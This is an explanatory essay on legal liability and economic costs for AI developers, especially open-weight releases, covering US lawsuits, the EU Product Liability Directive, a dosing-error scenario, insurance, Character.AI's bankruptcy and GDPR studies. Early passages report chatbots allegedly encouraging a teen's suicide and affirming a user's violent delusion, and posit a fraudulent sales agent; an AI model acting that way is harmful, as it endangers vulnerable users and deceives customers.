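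The suits against OpenAI began in August 2025 with *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had misused the chatbot in breach of its terms. Seven more suits followed in California courts on 6 November 2025. In December a bank acting for a woman's estate alleged that ChatGPT had confirmed her son's delusion that she was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. Ramakrishnan's 2026 list of the first suits over foundation models (large general-purpose models) cites complaints in all these OpenAI cases. The only court ruling it cites is in *Garcia*.

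Every AI company named as a defendant in that list, including Elon Musk's xAI, offers its own chatbot or helped build one. The injured families had an obvious company to sue, and it held the chat records. A family whose child used a small model on a home computer would have no obvious company to sue and no company holding the records, which may partly explain why nobody has brought such a case over an open-weight model.

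### Inferring carelessness from what a model did

Even when a chatbot has done something outrageous, a negligence plaintiff normally needs evidence of what the developer did wrong. Internal test results or an expert witness can provide it, but the expense lowers the value of a settlement and may deter people from suing. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to address this. If the plaintiff shows that the model malfunctioned, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

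The idea extends the rule from *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). A barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court allowed an inference of negligence because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people are careful. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define the equivalent for a model. It might have done something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, violated society's clear expectations of safety, or acted against its developer's specific intentions.

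A second proposal deals with financial and emotional losses. Courts would recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what the law forbids people to do, such as commit fraud. The customer of the dishonest sales agent would then have a claim.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can cover open-weight releases that product liability would not. But a malfunction becomes weak evidence of the developer's negligence once someone else has altered the weights. The warehouse owner controlled the barrel until it fell, whereas a developer may have released the model a year before a stranger fine-tuned it. The malfunction then suggests that somebody was careless, but it doesn't show who. The developer's intentions are also a poor test of whether the model malfunctioned if the modifier wanted it to behave differently.

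Courts could solve much of this by also asking for evidence that the released version behaves the same way before applying the inference to the original developer. Open weights make this unusually easy to check, because an expert can download the original file and put the same question to it, provided someone kept a record of the conversation. With a closed model, the developer may have replaced the version in question and may be the only one with a copy.

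Ramakrishnan's main reservation about liability, which applies to every developer, is that a company that looks hard for dangers creates documents a plaintiff can use against it. The threat of lawsuits therefore discourages companies from looking for dangers and from publishing what they find. He concludes that governments also need to regulate developers before harm occurs. Losing published test results would be especially damaging for open-weight models, because people who modify a model depend on those results to know what they are building on.

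### Software under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the EU market or first go into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.

Software is now a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The manufacturer is strictly liable. Countries can't cap the damages, and a licence can't exclude liability to the injured person.

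Only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Damage to reputation doesn't count, and neither does pure financial loss, so the client with the missed deadline would have to rely on other law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

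The injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts must ease this burden in several situations. They presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. This rule is close to what Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt, except that a European claimant never needs to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

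Parties may still dispute whether medical advice involves a product at all, because information as such isn't one. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author meant minutes. The makers of a medical chatbot will rely on that case. They will probably lose, because the software's purpose is to work out advice and the new text refers to hazardous behaviour by algorithms, but no court has ruled on the point.

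### Free weights and commercial activity

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, rather than the software's author, is liable for harm caused by defects in the software. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face as a hobby is therefore not liable under the Directive, even if a company later sells a product based on it.

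A developer has to meet both halves of that test, and each is uncertain for open weights. Under the Directive, open-source software has openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Many open-weight developers keep their training code and data private, and some restrict use. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A court might decide that publishing the weights and the code to run them is enough, but the lawmakers were writing about ordinary programs.

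A release can be commercial even if it is free. The rules cover products that a business supplies free of charge, for example in a sponsoring campaign. They also cover software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But posting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, and the rules usually don't apply to non-profit organisations.

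Alibaba could argue that it merely posts the Qwen weights on Hugging Face. A claimant would reply that the free weights bring business to Alibaba's cloud division, and that seems the better argument. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian firms, takes a similar view. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, does not expect the exclusion to cover a free tool on his company's own website, though he isn't certain.

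The exclusion protects hobbyists and most university laboratories. It is less likely to protect a five-person start-up that publishes a model and lives on consulting fees, because a company's size doesn't affect whether its activity is commercial. The EU's AI Act has separate open-source provisions with different conditions.

### Modifiers as manufacturers

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning a general model to give dosing advice would normally qualify, but training it to write shorter answers would not.

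Under this definition, a developer that lists medical fine-tuning among the foreseeable uses of its model makes it harder to call such fine-tuning substantial. The medical start-up would still be a manufacturer because it sells a product under its own name, but the developer would lose one argument for holding the start-up solely responsible.

A commercial developer normally has a defence if the defect arose after it released the product. It loses the defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and control includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification. Open-weight licences authorise anyone to modify the model, so a literal reading of the rule could make the developer liable for defects that strangers add.

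Courts have good reason to reject that reading. Under the Directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A general licence to the public does little more than that. The literal reading is more plausible when a developer approves a particular partner's modification, as Moonshot may have done through its authorised commercial arrangement with Cursor. A developer could state in its licence that it doesn't approve or supervise any particular change, though nobody knows yet whether that would work.

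The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that it didn't change. This is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model than to a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old door. Fine-tuning may slightly change billions of weights at once, and no separate part of the model contains the answer to a question about drug doses. The modifier would therefore have to show by testing that the original model made the same mistake at the same rate.

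### National laws and the missing liability directive

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports, while Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill on 4 December. The German government's draft kept the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software, according to heise online's *Update for liability law*.

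If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The national laws that implement the Directive will also differ slightly. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, so a commercial developer could have to pay there for a flaw that science couldn't detect at the time. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to presume a defect, which may conflict with the Directive.

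In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion to the Product Liability Directive. It would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law, mainly by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link. This would have been useful for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

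The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had made much the same point at a summit in Dublin, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

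The division doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Jahangir that several members, including Axel Voss, a centre-right German, see gaps in the law. Van Sparrentak's version would matter most to open-weight developers, because testing and development are the stages they control. It would also apply to closed developers at those stages, before anyone outside the company has used the model.

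### A dosing error traced through the chain

A developer publishes a general-purpose model free of charge and notes on the download page that it has not tested the model for medical use. A start-up with twelve employees fine-tunes it on medical text and sells the result as a patient chatbot, which runs on a hosting company's servers. A clinic puts the chatbot on its website under the start-up's name. A patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, which patients with her condition take once a week. The chatbot tells her to take it every day. After eight days she is in hospital because her bone marrow has almost stopped making blood cells.

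Her lawyer first needs to know where the error came from. An expert asks the original model and the fine-tuned one her question a thousand times each, because a model's answers vary between runs. If the original gives the wrong schedule 3 times and the fine-tuned version 210 times, the start-up's training is the likely cause. If both give it about 200 times, the error was already in the original model and the start-up failed to notice it.

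Under American negligence law, the clinic is the easiest party to hold liable. It owes the patient a duty as her healthcare provider, and letting a chatbot answer dosing questions without a pharmacist's review looks careless. The claim against the start-up is also strong, whichever way the test comes out. The start-up sold the chatbot for this purpose, and taking methotrexate daily is such a well-known and deadly mistake that a competent tester would have checked for it. Just as Buick should have inspected the wheel, the start-up should have inspected the model it built on.

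The developer has a good defence if the error arose in fine-tuning. If the original model made the same mistake, the patient still has to show that a reasonable developer would have tested a general model for it, despite the warning and the start-up's own duty to test. Her case would be stronger if the developer's records showed that it knew about the error and said nothing. The hosting company is probably not liable unless it caused the problem, for instance by compressing the weights so heavily that the answers got worse.

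In Europe, she doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless, assuming the model and the chatbot both came out in 2027 and the national law is in force. The start-up is the chatbot's manufacturer and is liable for its defects, including any in the weights it chose to build in. A chatbot that turns a weekly dose into a daily one has arguably malfunctioned as obviously as the exploding bottle. The clinic would be a manufacturer only if it had put its own name on the chatbot. Otherwise she would sue it under national medical negligence law. The host would be liable only if its own service was defective.

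The developer's liability depends mainly on why it released the weights. If a university laboratory released them under a genuinely open-source licence with no commercial purpose, the injured person can claim against the start-up but not the laboratory. A company that released them to promote its cloud service is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component if the error was already in the weights. A developer outside the EU can be liable too, and so can whoever imported the component into the EU. A download site such as Hugging Face is much less likely to be liable, unless it presents the model as its own or otherwise takes on a role that carries liability.

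The start-up and a liable developer are each responsible to the patient for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. Companies that use a small developer's software component can agree with the developer not to seek this money from it. The EU defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A small open-weight developer could try to put such a waiver in its licence, but the waiver wouldn't bind the patient. If the start-up is bankrupt, she can demand the full amount from the developer, which will have nobody to recover it from.

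## Estimating what liability costs each kind of developer

The developer left to compensate the arthritis patient alone also has to pay its lawyers, and it probably spent money on tests, records and insurance before anyone was hurt. Some of these costs grow with the business and others don't, so a rule that barely affects one developer can put another out of business.

### Five costs and what they grow with

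A developer's yearly cost of liability has five parts:

C = F + nD + p × min(A, W) + I + V

F is the fixed compliance cost, n is the number of lawsuits and D is the average cost of defending one. The third term, expected damages, is p, the chance of losing a large case that year, multiplied by the smaller of A, the award, and W, the assets the developer has available to pay it. A excludes any part of the award that an insurer would pay. I is the cost of insurance, and V is the profit lost on releases the developer gives up because of the rule.

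F does not grow with revenue or use. Testing a model for dosing errors or asking a lawyer what a statute requires costs about the same whether the model will have a thousand users or a hundred million. But F rises with the number of models and countries.

The number of claims, n, grows with use because more use means more people who might sue. The cost of defending a claim, D, hardly depends on the developer's size, because a small defendant needs the same kinds of expert as a large one. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so OpenAI had to pay its own when Mark Walters sued it, even though it won. In most of Europe, the loser pays much of the winner's bill.

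Expected damages grow with how much a model is used and how dangerous those uses are. A closed developer's revenue also grows with use because its customers pay for access, but when a developer releases open weights, its revenue is no longer tied to use. Alibaba earned no download fees from two billion downloads of Qwen, and a model released by three volunteers could end up in thousands of products.

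Insurers usually base premiums on revenue and their view of the risk, with a minimum charge that burdens small firms. V depends on the profit the abandoned release would have earned. A developer will give up a release if it expects the other four costs to exceed that profit, even if users would have gained far more from the model than the developer would have.

### Three developers under the same rule

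The following figures are illustrative. A new rule costs every developer $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice, and each developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million award against it. The start-up has $20 million in assets.

| | Closed lab | Open-weight start-up | University project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue or budget | $20 billion | $50 million | $3 million |
| Fixed cost as a share of revenue or budget | 0.025% | 10% | 167% |
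| Expected damages per year | $1 million | At most $0.2 million | Depends on the university's assets |

The fixed cost is 400 times as large a share of revenue for the start-up as for the lab, and the university project can't comply without more money. Defending a lawsuit at a cost of $2 million would take another 4% of the start-up's revenue, even if the start-up won.

The start-up's expected damages are lower than the lab's only because it can't pay more than it has. If a court awards the $100 million, the injured people collect at most $20 million from the start-up. Fixed costs hit small developers harder, but their limited assets partly shield them from large awards, at the victims' expense.

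The university project may not have this shield. It usually isn't a separate legal entity, so the injured person would sue the university, which may have substantial assets, though American state universities often have some immunity. A cautious university lawyer could stop the release over that risk alone.

Giving every developer the same 1% chance is unrealistic. If the start-up's model were as safe as the lab's but used 1/400 as much, its chance would be 0.0025% and its expected damages at most $500 a year. The fixed cost, F, would still be $5 million. F therefore matters far more than the size of possible awards for a small developer with few users, and anyone assessing a bill should estimate F first. If the start-up could comply for $500,000, the burden would fall from 10% of revenue to 1%.

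### When the award exceeds the assets

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's analysis, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the loss. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets y are smaller than L instead minimises x + p(x)y. The injurer therefore takes too little care, and takes none if its assets are small enough.

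Suppose a yearly test costs $150,000 and halves the chance of the $100 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so every developer ought to run it. The lab will, because it saves $500,000 in expected damages. Under strict liability the start-up saves only 0.5% of its $20 million, or $100,000, so it does better by skipping the test.

A negligence rule can change that decision. If the start-up runs the test, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Skipping the test carries a 1% chance of losing $20 million, an expected cost of $200,000, so the start-up pays for the test. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence.

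The advantage may be smaller in practice. Shavell assumes that a careless injurer pays for every accident, but a real plaintiff has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the accident in question. If courts could always tell whether it would have, skipping the test would again cost the start-up only $100,000 in expected damages. But courts often couldn't tell if the injury happened after a stranger fine-tuned the model.

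Shavell also worries that judgment-proof firms take on activities they should avoid altogether. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because most of the loss would fall on other people. A start-up has the same reason to publish a dangerous model. If liability drives a small developer out of the market, the public may be better off, depending on what the developer would have released.

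Defence costs make the shortage worse. Shavell counts legal services, the litigants' time and the running of the courts among the administrative costs of liability. If the start-up spends $2 million on its defence, only $18 million remains for the people it injured.

### Putting the harm into the price

A closed developer sells access to its model, so it can raise the price to cover the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose a model answers a billion questions a year and causes $1 million of expected harm. The developer can cover this by adding a tenth of a cent to the price of each answer. It can also charge a medical business more than one that drafts emails, which discourages riskier uses. Competition may stop it from passing on the whole amount.

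An open-weight developer gives its model away, so it has no sale price to raise to cover liability. It could recover the cost through its own API instead. If liability costs a tenth of a cent per answer and the API handles a tenth of all use, the developer has to add a full cent to each API answer, because nobody pays it for the other nine-tenths. A host such as Fireworks could then run the same weights without that charge and take the developer's customers.

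The developer could instead require large businesses to buy a licence. That would raise some money, but it would make the weights less attractive and make the release look more commercial under the EU's product liability rules.

Liability for the outputs of downloaded copies gives the largest open-weight developers, such as Alibaba and Google, the strongest reason to stop publishing weights. They have enough assets to pay a very large award in full, and they can't charge for downloaded copies. They could stop and stay in business because they also sell access to models on their own servers. Fixed costs mainly threaten small developers, whether open or closed.

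*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that broad liability standards implicitly favour closed models, because open-weight developers can't see or control what others do with the weights. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The argument is convincing for a duty to monitor use but weaker for a duty of reasonable care, because that standard allows for a developer's lack of control. The paper doesn't estimate what liability would cost developers.

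### What insurers cover

Insurance could replace a large, unlikely loss with a predictable yearly bill, but a developer with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, when someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A fair premium for the start-up's $100 million risk would be $1 million a year, of which $800,000 would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others.

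Insurers have also been limiting what they cover. An ordinary American business liability policy covers bodily injury and, for many businesses, defamation. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard policy wording that many American insurers get from Verisk, an insurance data company. One exclusion removes cover for both kinds of claim, and another removes it only for defamation and similar claims. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so two start-ups with policies that look similar may have very different protection. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any claim connected with AI under policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes.

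Some insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re insures companies against a model performing worse than promised. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers losses and legal claims from AI errors. AIUC, an American start-up, combines insurance with an outside audit.

These policies suit a deployer or closed developer better than someone who publishes weights. An insurer can examine a hospital's chatbot, count its users and require a pharmacist to review its answers. It can examine an open-weight developer's tests before release, but afterwards it can't count the copies or inspect the modifications. Shavell shows that insurers can reward care with a lower premium if they can see how careful a customer is. Otherwise, insurance weakens the customer's reason to be careful.

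A legislature could make insurance compulsory or require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may wrongly keep out people with few assets. A requirement to hold $100 million would exclude the start-up in the example no matter how safe its model was.

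### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

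Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had already cut costs by fine-tuning open-weight models instead of building its own, so free weights had helped it stay in the market.

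Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales still need court approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

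Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In the cost formula, W is what a developer has when the claim falls due. For Character.AI, that was about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation.

The company is selling its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Someone with an unpaid injury claim would therefore generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds or any insurance, not from the new owner. Secured lenders and the lawyers and bankers running the bankruptcy are usually paid first. The families who settled in January may still have been paid, especially as Google was part of the settlement, but anyone whose claim was still open in October faces a greater risk of going unpaid.

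The buyer wants the users and their chat histories, among other things. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. Character.AI has since said that under-18s' accounts won't transfer. A bankrupt open-weight developer might leave even less for its creditors, because its main product would be a file that anyone can already download and it would have few chat histories to sell.

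### Two economic models of openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified game to work out how developers would respond to rules about openness. In the game, a generalist trains a base model and a specialist fine-tunes it. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source (θ, from 0 to 1) and the penalty for falling short. The two developers bargain over how to share revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the base model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

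Greater openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper. The generalist loses income from licences and subscriptions, but it gains in reputation and no longer has to run the model for everyone. It opens a model that it would otherwise keep closed only if

penalty > θ × [α₁(δ − ε − c) + α₀]

Here α₁ is the revenue from the finished model, δ is the generalist's share of that revenue when the model is closed, ε is the gain in reputation and c is the saving in running costs, both per unit of revenue. The symbol α₀ stands for both the base model's initial performance and the cost of documenting and releasing it. The penalty has to be larger when the base model is better.

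Under the rule, the generalist can open the model just enough to meet the threshold, keep it closed and pay the penalty, or leave the market if both the threshold and the penalty are too high. A moderate rule can leave both the generalist and the specialist better off when the base model is weak, but when the base model is strong, the rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist.

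Qiu and colleagues' penalty resembles a fixed compliance cost that only developers of closed models pay, whereas developers of open models could also be liable for outputs. If opening the weights added expected damages of M, the penalty would have to exceed the right-hand side plus M, so a developer might turn down an exemption from paperwork to avoid lawsuits over a release. Qiu and colleagues also leave out injured outsiders, bankruptcy and competition among several generalists. Their game therefore can't show whether a liability rule would favour incumbents, but it shows that a costly rule can fail to produce any openness.

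Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study competition over two periods. An incumbent developer (Alibaba is one of their examples) chooses a high or low fee for its hosted service and decides how much to disclose. A deployer adapts the model for its customers and can switch to a new entrant's model in the second period.

Disclosure helps the deployer to adapt the incumbent's model now but also makes switching easier later. Experience works the other way, because a deployer that has learned one model's quirks finds it cheaper to stay. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this learning k and find three strategies:

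- When k is low, the incumbent discloses everything, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave ("Harvest").
- At middling values it keeps the high fee but discloses less, so that the deployer stays ("Defend").
- When k is high, it charges the low fee and discloses more than under Defend, because heavy early use ties the deployer to its model ("Dominate").

If a rule forces full disclosure on an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it switches to the high fee. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if society loses more from the higher fee than it gains from easier switching. With their illustrative values and k at 0.26, their formulas imply that the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the deployer's early work on the model falls by 42%, and total welfare falls by about 3%. With those values, however, the trap appears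 only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range they study.

Xu and colleagues leave out damages, and say a full assessment would also need to include compliance costs and safety benefits. Their three strategies still suggest that an incumbent selling cheap access to build up use would have the most reason to change its plans. A liability cost of 0.3 per unit of use would take 60% of the low fee but only 12% of the high one.

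### How developers may respond

A developer facing higher liability has several choices besides paying or leaving the market. Each would leave different evidence, but a developer could also make any of them for reasons unrelated to liability.

| Response | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | A developer that used to publish weights offers comparable new models only through an app or API | It can now earn more by selling access |
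| Delaying | The gap between a model's first sale and the release of its weights grows | It wants a commercial head start |
| Changing licence terms | New licences ban medical use, exclude some countries or make modifiers cover the developer's losses | It is worried about privacy or copyright law |
| Moving abroad | Staff and release decisions move, as well as the registered office | Tax, funding or access to chips |
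| Shrinking | Developers release fewer, smaller or more specialised models, or end projects | Computing costs or weak demand |

Meta's case shows how hard it is to tell why a developer stops releasing weights. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, publishing its gpt-oss weights while keeping its best models closed. Both companies faced American liability law, so the law alone can't explain their different choices. Qiu and colleagues' game offers a simpler explanation for Meta's change, because its developers prefer to keep their weights closed as their models improve.

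Perhaps a good rule should encourage developers to delay releasing weights. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for a few weeks before publishing the weights, and a developer can use such a period to find and fix dangerous errors while it still controls every copy. A delay of a year would hurt modifiers much more, because the model might be out of date by the time they got it.

Licence terms mostly move costs between companies, and a promise by a five-person start-up to cover the developer's losses is worth no more than the start-up's assets.

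A developer that moves abroad may still be sued where the injury happened, but a judgment against it can be hard to collect. If a liability rule in practice reached only American developers, users could switch to Chinese open-weight models, and the injuries would continue with less chance of compensation.

To separate liability from the other explanations, researchers would need to compare developers that a rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after it takes effect, as economists have done with European privacy law. They would also need to count both developers and models. If fifty small teams stopped publishing while Alibaba released fifty more versions of Qwen, the number of new models would stay the same.

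## Testing the estimate against rules that raised compliance costs

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the best-studied test of whether compliance costs favour large firms. The EU passed it in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. Organisations that handle Europeans' personal data need a legal basis for doing so, such as consent. They must also keep records, secure the data and delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

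The GDPR resembles a liability rule for AI in that it imposed fixed compliance costs and made businesses partly answerable for what their suppliers do. However, it has little to do with the content of a product's output.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of all firms' squared percentage market shares. A market split 50, 30 and 20 among three firms scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, while a monopoly scores 10,000.

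### Websites dropped suppliers but mostly kept Google

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors on 27,303 popular sites, scanning them 14 times between May and December 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. In the week after the GDPR's compliance deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%, and the vendor market's HHI, a measure of concentration, rose by 17%.

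The index rose only from 146 to 171, on a scale that runs to 10,000. But it is so low partly because Johnson and colleagues count each Google product as a separate vendor. Google's products together made up 28.8% of all links between sites and vendors before the deadline and 31.9% a week later. If Google were counted as one firm, it would contribute 829 points to the index before the deadline and 1,018 after, a rise of almost 190 points, and American regulators look closely at mergers that add 100.

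Of the sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Google also lost customers, but its rivals lost more. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a much smaller change. They followed more than 110,000 websites for 12 months before the deadline and 6 months after it. The HHI rose 16 points (1.7%) from 951, and Google's gain accounts for nearly all of that. Google's overall share rose 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points from 39.4% in visitor statistics but lost 1.1 points from 75.8% in video players.

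Peukert and colleagues' main data came from servers in California, so they show how sites treated American visitors, whom the law often didn't protect. Johnson and colleagues saw what a French visitor would see, and their main estimate covers the week of the sharpest change. The Johnson study is therefore the better guide to the immediate effect on businesses that the law clearly covered.

Neither study has a clean control group, because many sites outside Europe also serve Europeans or changed their practices anyway. Peukert and colleagues did check piracy sites, which have little reason to obey privacy law, and found no significant change. This result and the sudden drop at the deadline make the GDPR the likely cause of the short-run effect.

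### How long the effect lasted

By the end of 2018, overall market concentration (HHI) in Johnson and colleagues' data was within 1% of its starting point. Advertising, the category that regulators criticised most, had been 25% more concentrated a week after the deadline and was still 6.3% more concentrated in December. Sites had restored only a third of the vendor links they cut in the first week, and had added other vendors instead.

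The reasons for the rebound are unclear. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, which could explain about a fifth of it. Weak enforcement may explain more, since regulators issued no major fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million. Johnson and colleagues also looked at two later moments when websites had reason to expect stricter enforcement: a revision of the industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and a French compliance deadline in spring 2021. Both times, sites cut vendors and concentration rose again.

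If enforcement is the explanation, a liability rule would affect concentration as long as businesses expected to be sued. Private plaintiffs would enforce the rule, so enforcement wouldn't depend on a regulator's budget. But the effect could fade quickly if plaintiffs kept losing, as Mark Walters did.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

Concentration figures can miss products that disappear or never reach the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about 32% by the end of 2018. The entry rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

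Few people used the apps that left, so their disappearance probably did little harm. The loss of new apps matters more, because the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a cost increase would stop only the failures. Janßen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers can't predict success well, and that the law prevented many apps that people would have wanted. In their economic model, consumers lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

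A survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 supports the link to the GDPR. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The developers surveyed were still in business, so the survey probably understates the effect.

The estimate of the total effect is less certain. The GDPR covered almost every app, so Janßen and colleagues had no good comparison group. Entry began to fall in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. They attribute this to developers preparing for the law, but the app market may also have been filling up. Entry fell on Apple's App Store as well, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain it. The Apple comparison doesn't cover exits, some of which could be due to Google removing poor apps.

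Janßen and colleagues didn't measure market concentration. A market can lose a million little-used apps, or its future competitors, with almost no change in its HHI.

### Later studies and a contrary result

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States, from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the law raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms.

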